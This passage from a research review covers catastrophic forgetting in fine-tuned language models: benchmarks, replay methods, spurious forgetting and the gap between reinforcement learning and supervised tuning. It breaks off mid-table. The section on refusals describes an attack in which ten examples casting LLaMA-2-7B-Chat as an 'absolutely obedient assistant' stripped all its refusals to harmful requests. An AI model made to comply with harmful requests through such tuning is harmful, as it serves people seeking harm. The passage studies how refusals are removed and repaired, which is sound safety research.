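On these four tests, the Adapt-∞ formula gives a forgetting rate of 14.1% if the first change is measured from the untuned model, or 15.5% if it is measured from the model after math. Both are fairly close to LLaMA3-8B's 18.1%, but the average combines very different outcomes. The math score fell by 74% during the e-commerce stage and finished at 40% of its best. The search score fell by 68% at the same stage, then recovered more than half of that loss. Customer service finished only 13% below its best score.

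The score on MMLU, which is also one of LLaMA3-8B's six benchmarks, fell from 79.2 to 67.3 during the e-commerce stage but was 79.5, its highest, after the last stage. The stepwise formula would give a 15% drop for the e-commerce stage, although the model had lost nothing on MMLU by the end.

Wang and colleagues repeated the tests three times. For search, customer service and instruction following, the standard deviations were at most 1.7 points, far too small to explain the 30-point fall in search. They tested only one order of stages because developers usually teach each ability after the ones it requires, so their results can't show how much the order affects forgetting.

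## Do other models and real training pipelines forget as much?

In experiments where researchers train a model on one narrow task after another, other models have forgotten as much as LLaMA3-8B or more. Widely used models usually forget less when their developers turn a base model into an assistant. In the released models that Harmon and colleagues tested, instruction tuning changed 7% to 13% of answers from right to wrong and a similar share from wrong to right.

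### Laboratory streams from 2023

Three experiments from 2023 did much to establish that repeated tuning damages language models. The models they used are weak by today's standards and the scores are out of date, but the experiments still show which conditions cause large drops in performance.

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained several models on five writing tasks in a fixed order: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines. After each task, they tested the models on general benchmarks. Their forgetting rate is the percentage drop from the initial score, averaged over the five stages. The table shows results for four sizes of BLOOMZ on MMLU and on RACE, a reading comprehension test.

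| BLOOMZ parameters | MMLU, before and after | Forgetting rate | RACE, before and after | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2 → 23.8 | 9.5% | 36.8 → 27.3 | 18.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 → 24.5 | 10.7% | 42.7 → 30.1 | 24.3% |
| 3 billion | 30.0 → 24.3 | 14.6% | 48.3 → 31.4 | 27.6% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1 → 25.6 | 18.4% | 48.8 → 33.1 | 26.8% |

The largest model's 18.4% on MMLU is not directly comparable to LLaMA3-8B's 18.1%, because the two rates are defined differently. A model that lost 18.4% after the first task and then stayed level would have a rate of 18.4% by Luo and colleagues' formula, but less than 4% by the stepwise formula.

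In *CITB*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) used a much smaller model, T5-small, with fewer than 100 million parameters. They tuned it on 100 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and then taught it 19 dialogue tasks, one at a time, with 500 examples each. By the end, scores on the dialogue tasks were on average 4.6 Rouge-L points lower than just after the model learned each task. Without the initial round of tuning, the average drop was 10.8 points. When they replayed 50 stored examples from every earlier task, scores rose by an average of 1.6 points instead.

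T5-small lost only 2.8 points on a longer, more varied stream of 38 tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that longer and more diverse streams cause less forgetting. However, they also cut the training data to 100 examples per task, so the longer stream had 3,800 examples in total and the shorter one 9,500. In their tests on the shorter stream, backward transfer got worse as the number of examples per task grew, so the cut could explain part of the difference.

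The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. Replacing each task's description and examples with a bare identifier raised the loss on the 38-task stream from 2.8 to 30.3 points. The model can use a full description to identify the task, so new training interferes less with the old tasks.

In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took five chat models that could already follow instructions and trained each one on eight tasks in turn, with 5,000 examples per task. The tasks included Chinese opinion classification, German text simplification, Python completion and arithmetic. The table shows how this training affected two versions of LLaMA-2-Chat on six general tests, four of which also appear in the LLaMA3-8B experiment.

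| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.6 → 46.4 | 54.6 → 41.9 |
| GSM (math) | 26.1 → 3.5 | 43.1 → 2.1 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 40.2 → 30.1 | 49.7 → 19.5 |
| TydiQA (several languages) | 23.5 → 33.2 | 27.7 → 32.3 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 70.6 → 77.9 | 81.5 → 82.1 |
| PIQA (common sense) | 76.2 → 76.5 | 78.2 → 77.2 |
| Average change | −2.6 | −13.3 |

Both models lost nearly all their measured math ability, while their common sense scores barely changed and their TydiQA scores improved. The paper's abstract gives the larger model's initial math score as 28.8 instead of 43.1, but the final score is about 2 either way.

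The average change hides much of the forgetting. The smaller model's average fell by only 2.6 points because gains in reading and TydiQA offset most of a 22.6-point loss in math. On the eight tasks in the stream, the five models finished 5.9 to 15.4 points below their scores just after learning each task.

### A small stream from 2026

Narrow streams can still cause severe forgetting. Li, Vaccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources*, taught Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, to configure software that manages a network of computers. For example, an operator might ask that at most 64 megabytes enter the cloud during a run, and the model must choose settings that meet this limit at the current prices and capacities. They froze the model, trained a small adapter in eight stages, and ran the chosen settings in a simulator.

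A configuration scores 0 if it is as good as the best settings an extensive search could find, and 1 if it is no better than the default. Forgetting is the average rise in this score from its best earlier value. When each stage introduced a new kind of request, forgetting was 0.23 to 0.26 across two stage orders, so the model lost about a quarter of the possible improvement over the default on older requests.

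In another stream, the same requests were repeated but prices and capacities changed, so the best settings changed too. The model could no longer infer the right answer from the wording of a request and had to infer it from the description of the network. Forgetting rose to between 0.67 and 0.70. Replaying 50 stored examples from each earlier stage kept forgetting at or below 0.07 in both streams.

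Li and colleagues call these results preliminary. They tested one small model, only in simulation, and replay was the only protection against forgetting they tried. They also repaired invalid outputs before scoring them, which probably makes the losses without replay look smaller than they would be in practice.

### What widely used models lose

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models that developers had already released with the versions from which training had started, using 12 benchmarks with nearly 100 subdomains. For instruction tuning, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and its programming version, Qwen2.5-Coder. The table gives the share of questions each model lost and gained, after the correction for guessing. The last row also covers common sense and language, which the table does not list separately.

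| Category | Qwen2.5 3B, lost / gained | Qwen2.5 32B, lost / gained | Llama 3.1 8B, lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 11.7% / 7.9% | 15.2% / 3.0% | 25.3% / 3.9% |
| Knowledge | 6.8% / 13.3% | 15.3% / 7.7% | 20.6% / 10.8% |
| Liberal arts | 8.7% / 7.2% | 5.3% / 4.6% | 7.6% / 9.8% |
| Science and technology | 6.5% / 11.4% | 4.4% / 9.5% | 5.9% / 15.1% |
| Logic | 10.9% / 10.2% | 4.6% / 9.0% | 10.9% / 17.0% |
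| Math | 7.7% / 18.9% | 4.5% / 15.9% | 7.3% / 19.3% |
| All categories | 8.5% / 10.5% | 6.7% / 8.2% | 10.8% / 11.4% |

In the version of the paper published at ICLR 2026, Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%. Overall forgetting was low for every size of Qwen2.5 and just inside the moderate range for Llama 3.1. Losses were largest in culture and knowledge. All the instruction-tuned models gained in math, by 14.4% to 21.7%, and the researchers attribute these gains largely to better use of knowledge already in the base models.

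The category names can mislead. "Culture" consists of two BBH tasks, judging whether statements about sport are plausible and recommending movies. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories, as well as general facts. History, law and politics come under liberal arts, where these three models lost only 5% to 9%. The results therefore don't show that instruction tuning erases cultural or factual knowledge in general.

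### Why the results differ

Harmon and colleagues counted forgetting item by item. This shows more forgetting than average scores would, because in an average, gains offset losses. Item-level counting therefore can't explain why real pipelines appear to forget less. Gains exceeded losses in Llama 3.1 and in every size of Qwen2.5. Only the Coder models lost more than they gained, by 5.6 points at 3 billion parameters and by less than 2 points at larger sizes.

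The breadth of the training data probably matters more. Harmon and colleagues' tables include two pairs of models with the same starting point:

- **Llama 3.1 8B:** Meta's general instruction tuning cost 10.8% of answers. OpenMath2, a version trained on math, lost 28.8%. Even in the math category it lost more than it gained, 17.1% against 6.9%.
- **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:** OpenThinker3, trained on a mixture of reasoning problems, lost 8.4%. A version trained on code reasoning lost 17.7%.

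The paper lists OpenMath2 among models trained from an instruction-tuned version, but the ceilings in the paper's table match those of the base Llama model. Neither pair isolates the effect of breadth, because the datasets also differ in size and quality. Some of the losses come from answer format, since the code-trained models often put their answers inside a Python program.

Luo and colleagues tested breadth more directly by adding 10,000 general instructions from Alpaca to their stream of writing tasks. LLaMA-7B's score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7 to 30, compared with 26.8 without the added instructions, so they prevented about 40% of the loss.

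Forgetting also depends on training settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated recent experiments that had reported severe forgetting, but varied the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size, the number of examples per update. When they taught Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, lowering both settings reduced the score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on a set of older abilities. In another experiment, they taught a model science questions and then tool use. Using gentler settings only in the second stage was enough to preserve what the model had learned about science.

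A researcher who picks the training settings that score best on the new task may cause forgetting that was easy to avoid. Luo and colleagues used one fixed recipe for every BLOOMZ model. Commercial developers can try many recipes and reject those that lower scores on general benchmarks, so the models they release tend to be ones that forgot less.

The studies also start from different kinds of models. Harmon and colleagues' instruction-tuning results start from base models, which can gain a lot just by learning to answer as requested. Most laboratory streams start from tuned models, which have already made those gains and can only lose them. But earlier broad tuning can also reduce forgetting. Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned on general instructions, had a forgetting rate of 18.1% on MMLU in Luo and colleagues' stream, compared with 34.6% for LLaMA-7B. T5-small also forgot less after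 its initial tuning on 100 tasks.

BLOOMZ seems to be an exception. Its forgetting rate on MMLU was 18.4%, compared with 13.5% for BLOOM, its base model. But BLOOMZ started with a higher score and still ended slightly higher, at 25.6 against 24.8.

Released models usually go through other kinds of training besides instruction tuning. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds and found that instruction tuning changed models' abilities the most, while later training on human preferences could restore part of what they had lost. The released versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 include preference training, so Harmon and colleagues' figures may partly reflect this recovery.

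Finally, comparing a model before and after one round of development doesn't show what would happen over several more rounds. The LLaMA3-8B experiment used broad datasets, like those in real pipelines, but trained the model on them one at a time, as in a laboratory stream. Its 18.1% stepwise rate suggests that broad datasets don't prevent forgetting under sequential training, though gentler training settings might have reduced the forgetting.

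### Do larger models forget less?

Luo and colleagues found that forgetting increased with size, while Harmon and colleagues found that it decreased. Both trends are weaker than they look.

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. All four BLOOMZ models finished close to that, and the largest fell furthest because it started highest, as Luo and colleagues also suggest. RACE has four options too, but the trend there reverses when each model's loss is measured as a share of its margin over chance. The smallest model lost 81% of that margin and the largest lost 66%.

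TRACE gives stronger evidence that larger models can forget more. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat started ahead of the 7-billion-parameter version on MMLU and BBH but finished well behind it on both, so its larger drop can't be explained by both models falling to the same floor. TRACE found the same pattern in Vicuna, another chat model. The larger version fell from 56.2 to 37.9 on MMLU, while the smaller one fell from 51.3 to 49.5.

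Harmon and colleagues found that forgetting fell from 8.5% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 6.7% in the 32-billion-parameter one. Leftover guessing could explain about half of that difference, because smaller models guess more often. By the estimate used earlier for Llama 3.1 8B, fresh guesses could explain up to 4.7 points of forgetting at 3 billion parameters and 3.8 at 32 billion.

The drop in Qwen2.5-Coder, from 13.0% to 8.4%, is too large to be due to guessing. Larger models also answered more questions correctly before tuning. As a share of those correct answers, forgetting fell from 17% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 9% in the largest.

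Later studies also disagree:

- *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 forgot much less than a 0.5-billion-parameter one.
- *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports more forgetting in larger models.
- *RL's Razor* (2025) found the same trade-off between new and old abilities in Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.
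- *CapTrack*, which includes models of up to 80 billion parameters, found no consistent relationship. Smaller models did worse mainly on abilities related to citing sources.

One possible explanation is the amount of training data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay* suggests that larger models forget less than smaller ones when trained on very large datasets, such as those for continued pretraining, but more in ordinary fine-tuning. Harmon and colleagues' tables don't fit this well. When Alibaba continued pretraining Qwen2.5 on code, forgetting showed no clear trend with size: it was 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% from the smallest model to the largest. When other developers tuned Qwen2.5 on the small s1.1 reasoning dataset, forgetting fell steadily with size, from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 3.9% at 32 billion.

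Spare capacity may matter more than size. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models pretrained on less text are easier to fine-tune. A small model pretrained on a lot of text may have little room left for new information, so it overwrites the old. This could explain the Qwen2.5 trend, but it predicts the opposite of the TRACE result. Meta pretrained both sizes of LLaMA-2 on the same 2 trillion tokens, so by this explanation the larger model should have more spare capacity and forget less.

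The learning rate could also distort comparisons between model sizes. Luo and colleagues used the same rate for all four BLOOMZ models, although a rate that suits a small model may be too high for a large one. Unless researchers tune the rate for each size, they can't tell whether a larger model forgot more because of its size or because its learning rate was too high.

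## When scores fall, what has the model lost?

A model that scores lower after a new round of tuning has often lost access to an ability rather than the ability itself. In several experiments, the ability came back after researchers trained the model on other material or reversed one part of the change to its weights. But some of the loss is real, and it grows as training continues.

### Three explanations for a wrong answer

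Suppose a model used to answer this exam question correctly: "What is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra. Reply with one letter." After further tuning, a scoring program marks its reply wrong. If the reply is "A", the model may no longer know the answer. If it is "Geography", the model is naming the topic instead of answering, and may still know the capital. If it is "Canberra", the model knows the answer, but the program accepts only a letter.

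| Explanation | Typical output | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge is gone | Wrong content in the right form | New prompts and brief retraining on other examples of the task don't bring the answer back |
| The model no longer does what the instruction asks | A response to some other task | A clearer prompt, or brief retraining on other examples of the task, brings the answer back |
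| The test rejects the form | Right content in the wrong form | A human grader or a more lenient program accepts the answer |

If an answer returns after training that couldn't have taught it, the model must have kept the knowledge. Failure to recover an answer is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a different prompt or more training might still have worked.

### What worsened outputs look like

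In InsCL, their study of replay, Wang and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B on 16 categories of tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, one after another and without replay. They then collected outputs whose Rouge-L scores had fallen. Five graduate students sorted 3,000 of these, 200 from each of the 15 earlier categories, by whether the output was still related to the instruction.

Most of the worsened outputs still followed the instruction in ten of the fifteen categories, but not in the other five. In three of those five, Program Execution, Code and Comprehension, more than 80% were unrelated to the instruction. Program Execution, in which the model applies a stated procedure to its input, also had the highest forgetting rate, despite having the third-largest training set.

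The paper's sample cases show that "unrelated" covers both of the last two explanations in the table. One instruction asks for the topic of a trivia question about which newspaper employed Clark Kent. The expected output is "superman, clark kent". The output labeled unrelated is "planet", which looks like an attempt to answer the question itself, since Kent worked for the *Daily Planet*. Another instruction asks for a command to be turned into codes such as "I_TURN_LEFT". The output labeled unrelated is "turn left twice", which gives the correct first two moves in the wrong notation.

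Outputs that followed the instruction are also ambiguous. Answering 170 when the correct number is 172 is a real error. But in another case, the expected answer is "He is my boyfriend" and the output listed as worsened is "We have a close relationship." That output may be reasonable, but its Rouge-L score is low because the two sentences share no words. The hand check is therefore better evidence of where models stop following instructions than of how much they have forgotten.

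Harmon and colleagues saw similar problems in released models trained heavily on reasoning. Besides the code-trained models that answered inside Python programs, some gave a number instead of the required letter when the options were numbers. Measured forgetting in these models depends heavily on how the test program extracts answers, so rescoring the outputs is an easy check to make before concluding that a model has lost knowledge.

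### Skills that return without new practice

In their image-and-text experiment, Maharana and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 on a series of datasets. Under sequential tuning, the model learned to describe images in Chinese from the M3IT dataset, but did this poorly after training on three more. Training on the next dataset, VisionFLAN, brought the skill back. VisionFLAN contains no Chinese, so at least part of the skill must have survived.

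To find out which examples were responsible, they returned to the model as it was before training on VisionFLAN and trained it on equal-sized subsets of that dataset. One subset was random, and they chose the others for their similarity to M3IT's Chinese examples, comparing either gradients or the outputs of the model's internal layers.

An example's gradient measures how its loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and training uses the gradient to adjust the weights to lower the loss. Two examples with similar gradients therefore change the model in similar ways, even if they are in different languages. The subset with the most similar gradients in the LoRA matrices restored the Chinese skill best. The next best subset had similar outputs from the layer that passes image information to the language model.

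Maharana and colleagues conclude that indirect reminders can be enough to recover a skill. However, they analyzed only one skill this way, and its score, which measures overlap with reference captions, can't show whether the model had been writing bad Chinese or had stopped writing Chinese.

### Spurious forgetting

With real datasets, it is hard to rule out that the recovery training taught the missing knowledge again. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* by inventing 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and company city. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of these people, tuned it to answer questions about them, and then tuned it on questions about 20,000 people who weren't in its earlier training data.

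Accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps, and later rose only to about 20%. To see whether the model still had the facts, Zheng and colleagues took copies of it from many points in training, briefly retrained each copy on questions about half of the first group, and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained none of the tested facts, so a model that had lost those facts would have scored near zero.

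Recovered accuracy was still nearly 100% after the first 150 steps and 96% at the end. The true gap is probably even larger, because the recovery test required the whole answer to be right, while the 10% figure is based only on the first token.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They divide performance into knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. In this experiment, the model lost its task alignment almost at once, then lost about 4% of its knowledge over the rest of training.

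The experiment is artificial, since a model tuned on real instructions has to do much more than recall a birthday. But when Zheng and colleagues tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on the eight tasks in TRACE, accuracy on some tasks similarly fell, occasionally to zero, and rose again during training on later tasks.

### Which task does the model infer?

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed a closely related explanation. As Harmon and colleagues summarize it, fine-tuning skews which task a model infers from a prompt, rather than erasing its capabilities. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work for the finding that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

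*Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* tests this kind of explanation inside the model. It separates the probability of an answer y to a prompt x into two parts:

$$P(y\mid x)=\int P(y\mid x,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta$$

Here θ is the task, P(θ | x) is the probability that the model infers that task from the prompt x, and P(y | x, θ) is the probability that it gives the answer y once it has inferred the task. Suppose a model gives the right antonym 90% of the time when it recognizes that the prompt asks for one, and never otherwise. If tuning lowers its chance of recognizing the task from 100% to 30%, its accuracy falls from 90% to 27%, even though it is still right 90% of the time when it recognizes the task.

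The researchers represented each task by a function vector, a list of numbers computed from the model's internal activity during that task. To find the relevant parts of the model, they gave it worked examples with shuffled answers, which normally cause it to fail. They then replaced the activity of one attention head at a time (a component that moves information between tokens) with that head's average activity on correct examples. The function vector is the sum of the average activities of the ten heads that did most to restore the right answer.

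The researchers added the original function vector, which signals the old task, back into tuned models. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, rose by an average of 7.3 points in one comparison. Subtracting the vector for the newest task also helped, raising one model's HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1. Restoring the signal wouldn't have helped if tuning had destroyed the old ability. The researchers conclude that new functions overshadow the old ones without overwriting them.

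These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried adding the vector at five layers and reported the best result. They also found that after LLaMA-2-7B-Chat trained on a series of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without worked examples in the prompt and from 59.0 to 24.2 with five. If the model had only misunderstood what was wanted, as a simple version of the theory holds, the examples should have helped. The researchers' explanation is that tuning also damages the model's ability to infer a task from examples. So when a prompt fails to restore an answer, that is weak evidence that the model has lost the knowledge.

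### How new training hides old knowledge

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions at the start of the second round, so each step that lowered the loss on the new people raised it on the old ones. The first 150 steps changed the weights along much the same directions as the earlier question tuning, which suggests that they mainly undid that tuning. Later steps moved the weights in quite different directions, especially in the layers closest to the input.

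Freezing those layers therefore raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to as much as 44%, while accuracy on the new ones stayed above 99%. On TRACE, freezing the bottom three layers raised the average score from 47.4 to 53.2. Replaying a fifth of the old data worked much better on the questions about invented people, raising accuracy on the old ones to 77%. Even with replay, the model initially lost its alignment with the old task, but regained it as training went on.

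Palit and colleagues explain how new facts can hide old ones and why the old ones sometimes reappear without replay. They trained a small model on two sets of invented people, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists, so that, for example, no city was a hometown in both sets. They then tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's list. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

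Questions about different people share most of their wording, so the model represents them in partly similar ways. In a simplified version of the model, the representation h_a of an old fact changes at a rate of approximately

$$\dot{h}_a=-\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_B$$

where α measures how much structure the questions share and δ̄_B is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old representations shift together.

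Suppose the model gives "Boston", the correct answer to an old question, a score of 5. The next-best city on A's list scores 2 and the best on B's list scores 3. If the common shift adds 4 to every city on B's list, the best of them scores 7 and the model answers with it instead of Boston. Boston still leads its own list by 3 points, and removing the shift makes it the answer again. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average shift from the small model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

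The partial recovery depends on normalization, a standard step that keeps each representation at a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, a large shared shift shrinks the differences between people. This does little harm while the model is still wrong about the new people, but once it has learned them, the shift does more harm and training reverses it. Meanwhile, changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss.

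Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on real text, by teaching it one of two kinds of new fact:

- **Invented people with random attributes:** Recall of old facts collapsed, recovered and then declined, as in the small model.
- **Real products and their manufacturers:** Recall of old facts fell and never recovered. The kind of product is a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared shift stayed useful and training had no reason to reverse it.

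They next removed the single strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Most of the facts that seemed permanently lost after training on the product data were therefore still in the model, but hidden. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so it is more useful as a diagnostic than as a remedy. The experiments used one fairly small pretrained model and tested facts rather than whole skills.

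In the small model, higher learning rates deepened the temporary collapse. So some of the damage that gentler training settings prevented in Joshi and colleagues' experiments may also have been loss of access.

### Learning from the model's own outputs

The new training text can also differ from what the model would write itself. Suppose a model answers a question with "It's 4" 60% of the time, "Four" 10% of the time and something wrong the remaining 30%. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and rewards the correct ones. It can reach perfect accuracy by moving only the 30% of probability on wrong answers, keeping the two correct wordings in the same proportions. If a supervised dataset always gives "Four", the model must move 90% of its probability to match, including the 60% that was already on a correct answer.

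*RL's Razor* reports that this distance predicts forgetting. The researchers tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions or tool use, with many different training settings for each method. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on six older benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised tuning lowered them. They measured the distance from the starting model as

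$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where x is a prompt from the new task τ, y is a possible response, and π₀ and π are the probabilities that the model gives it before and after tuning. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if nothing has changed. It becomes large when the tuned model rarely gives responses that the original favored.

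KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment. In the image experiment, no measure of how far the weights had moved accounted for more than 58%. KL divergence is also practical to monitor, because calculating it requires only prompts from the new task. The researchers say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities. The common shift that Palit and colleagues found may partly explain this, but they studied only supervised training.

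In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised tuning, the model learns from its own outputs and from wrong answers. To separate these two effects, *RL's Razor* compares four training methods on science questions. The two that used the current model's outputs forgot less, whether or not they also used wrong answers. Supervised tuning on text generated by a model already trained with reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning itself. How well a model keeps its old abilities therefore seems to depend on the text it learns from, not the algorithm.

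Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Supervised tuning on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did, for a similar gain on the new task. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially.

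The result for answers written in advance is surprising. *RL's Razor* proves that keeping only a model's correct answers gives the distribution closest to the original among those that are always correct, so in principle those answers should be ideal training data. They may have fallen short because a model trained repeatedly on a fixed sample learns the particular wordings in that sample, not the full range of answers it could have given. The learning rate may also matter. Lowering it reduced forgetting in these runs, but the model then learned less of the new task.

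Harmon and colleagues, by contrast, found that reinforcement learning and supervised tuning on written-out reasoning had such similar effects that they reported the two together. But the released models also differ in their starting points, data and amount of training, which could easily hide any effect of the method. The controlled experiments are therefore better evidence about the cause.

The released models show that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee retention. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, trained with reinforcement learning, forgot a lot in many categories. Harmon and colleagues attribute this mainly to its poor adherence to prompts, including occasional random text in several languages. The model in *ACLArena*, trained mostly with reinforcement learning, also forgot a lot.

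### Do refusals disappear in the same way?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a small amount of further tuning can undo that training. Zheng and colleagues repeated an earlier attack on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, training it for ten passes on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant. The model resisted every harmful request in a standard test before the attack and none afterward.

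They then wrote ten harmful requests, paired them with refusals from the original model, and trained the damaged model on these pairs for ten passes, which raised its resistance to about 99%. Ten examples are far too few to replace the original safety training, which typically uses more than 100,000, so most of what the model had learned about refusing must have survived. This recovery closely resembles that of the facts about invented people.

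Freezing the bottom six layers during the attack reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 99.8% to 1.2%, while freezing three reduced it only to 79.6%. Zheng and colleagues present this as evidence of spurious forgetting, not as a defense against attacks. But the model with six frozen layers may have kept refusing partly because it never learned the obedient identity.

The experiment shows how fragile refusals can be, but its examples were designed to remove them. There is less direct evidence here about ordinary tuning. Chen, Razin and colleagues included two safety tests among their measures of forgetting because earlier work had found that fine-tuning often weakens safety behavior. Their main comparison averages those tests with others, such as math, so the smaller average drop under reinforcement learning doesn't show that it preserved refusals in particular any better.

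These experiments also don't show whether replaying safety examples during ordinary tuning would preserve refusals. Zheng and colleagues added their ten refusals after the damage, which tests repair rather than prevention. A direct test would be to tune the same model on ordinary instructions with and without a small share of refusals, then measure how often each version complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Both measures are needed because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score.

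## How much old data has to be replayed, and when?

In a short sequence of narrow tasks, 20 stored examples per earlier task can prevent most forgetting. A broad instruction dataset probably needs more, because the stored examples have to cover every ability the developer wants to keep. Researchers disagree about when to replay old data. One method from 2026 replays most often at the start of training, while another starts with no replay and adds it as the model forgets.

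### What 1% replay means

Before the eight-task experiment that produced Continual-T0, Scialom and colleagues taught T0 one new task at a time and replayed 0%, 0.25% or 1% of each old dataset. The three tasks were simplifying text, writing headlines that contain a given word, and writing haiku. Without replay, the model's accuracy on 12 other datasets collapsed. With 0.25% it was almost stable, and with 1% it stayed level. Neither T0's training data nor the replay buffer included those 12 datasets, so replaying some tasks protected others. The amount of replay had no visible effect on how well the model learned the new task.

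T0 then learned all eight tasks in turn with 1% replay. The 3-billion-parameter model finished at 98.0% of the upper bound set by single-task specialists, and the 11-billion-parameter model at 99.8%. On the 12 other datasets, accuracy fell only from 48.2 to 46.6 in the smaller model and from 65.6 to 64.4 in the larger one. The eight-task experiment had no run without replay, so only the single-task tests show how much replay contributed.

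The 1% was more data than it sounds. Scialom and colleagues used 100,000 examples per dataset, repeating small datasets and cutting large ones, so 1% meant 1,000 examples from each. If each of T0's 50 earlier datasets contributed 1,000 examples, the model trained on 50,000 old examples and 100,000 new ones, so a third of its training data was old. Even 0.25% would come to 12,500 old examples, or 11% of the training data. The smallest new dataset had 2,019 questions and answers about COVID-19, so 1,000 replayed examples could include up to half of them.

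The 50 datasets also made the buffer varied, which may be why replay protected tasks that weren't in it. A developer whose model has trained on one narrow dataset has less reason to expect this protection. But the earlier tuning wasn't necessary for remembering the new tasks. When Scialom and colleagues repeated the experiment with T5, the pretrained model from which T0 was built, it remembered the eight tasks about as well as T0 had. Its final haiku score, for example, was 62.3, compared with 63.0 for a specialist. T5 had no earlier instruction datasets to replay, so old examples would have made up at most 7,000 of the 107,000 in the last stage, or less than 7%. A model with random initial weights couldn't learn the tasks properly even one at a time. Scialom and colleagues conclude that the ability to keep learning comes from pretraining.

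In the LLaMA3-8B stream, 1% of a 25,000-example training set would be 250 examples. A random 250 from Natural Instructions would include only about 12 verification examples. So the same percentage can cover a single-task dataset well but give parts of a broad one almost no protection against forgetting.

### Replaying at growing intervals

MSSR, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, borrows from spaced repetition, in which people review what they have learned at longer and longer intervals. It gives each stored example an estimated memory strength between 0 and 1, which shrinks at every training step:

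$$m_{i,t+1}=m_{i,t}\,e^{-h_{i,t}},\qquad h_{i,t}=\frac{\alpha+\gamma\,\phi(\hat{\ell}_{i,t})}{S_{i,t}}$$

Here m is the memory strength of example i at step t, and h is its decay rate. The constant α is a decay rate that applies to every example. The second term grows with the example's loss, where ℓ̂ is the loss rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, φ is an S-shaped function, and γ controls how much the loss matters. A higher value of S, the example's stability, slows the decay. With the default settings and a stability of 1, memory strength halves in about 61 steps for an example with the lowest possible loss and in about 3 steps for one with the highest. Replaying an example resets its strength to 1 and raises its stability, so it decays more slowly afterwards.

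The interval between replays also grows:

$$\Delta_{k+1}=\Delta_k\left(1+\eta\,e^{-\rho k}\right)$$

Δ_k is the number of steps before the k-th replay, η sets how fast the intervals grow at first, and ρ makes that growth slow down. By default, the first four intervals are 100, 148, 214 and 307 steps. At each replay, the probability of choosing example i is

$$p_i=\frac{m_i^{-\zeta}}{\sum_j m_j^{-\zeta}}$$

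where ζ controls the preference for weak memories. At its default value of 1, the method is four times as likely to choose an example with strength 0.2 as one with strength 0.8. The share of old examples in each mixed batch also shrinks over time.

Lu and colleagues tuned models on Alpaca-GPT4, then grade-school math, then competition math. The table shows the average of the models' final scores on MMLU and the two kinds of math.

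| Model | No replay | Fixed replay | MSSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.1 | 52.8 | 54.5 |
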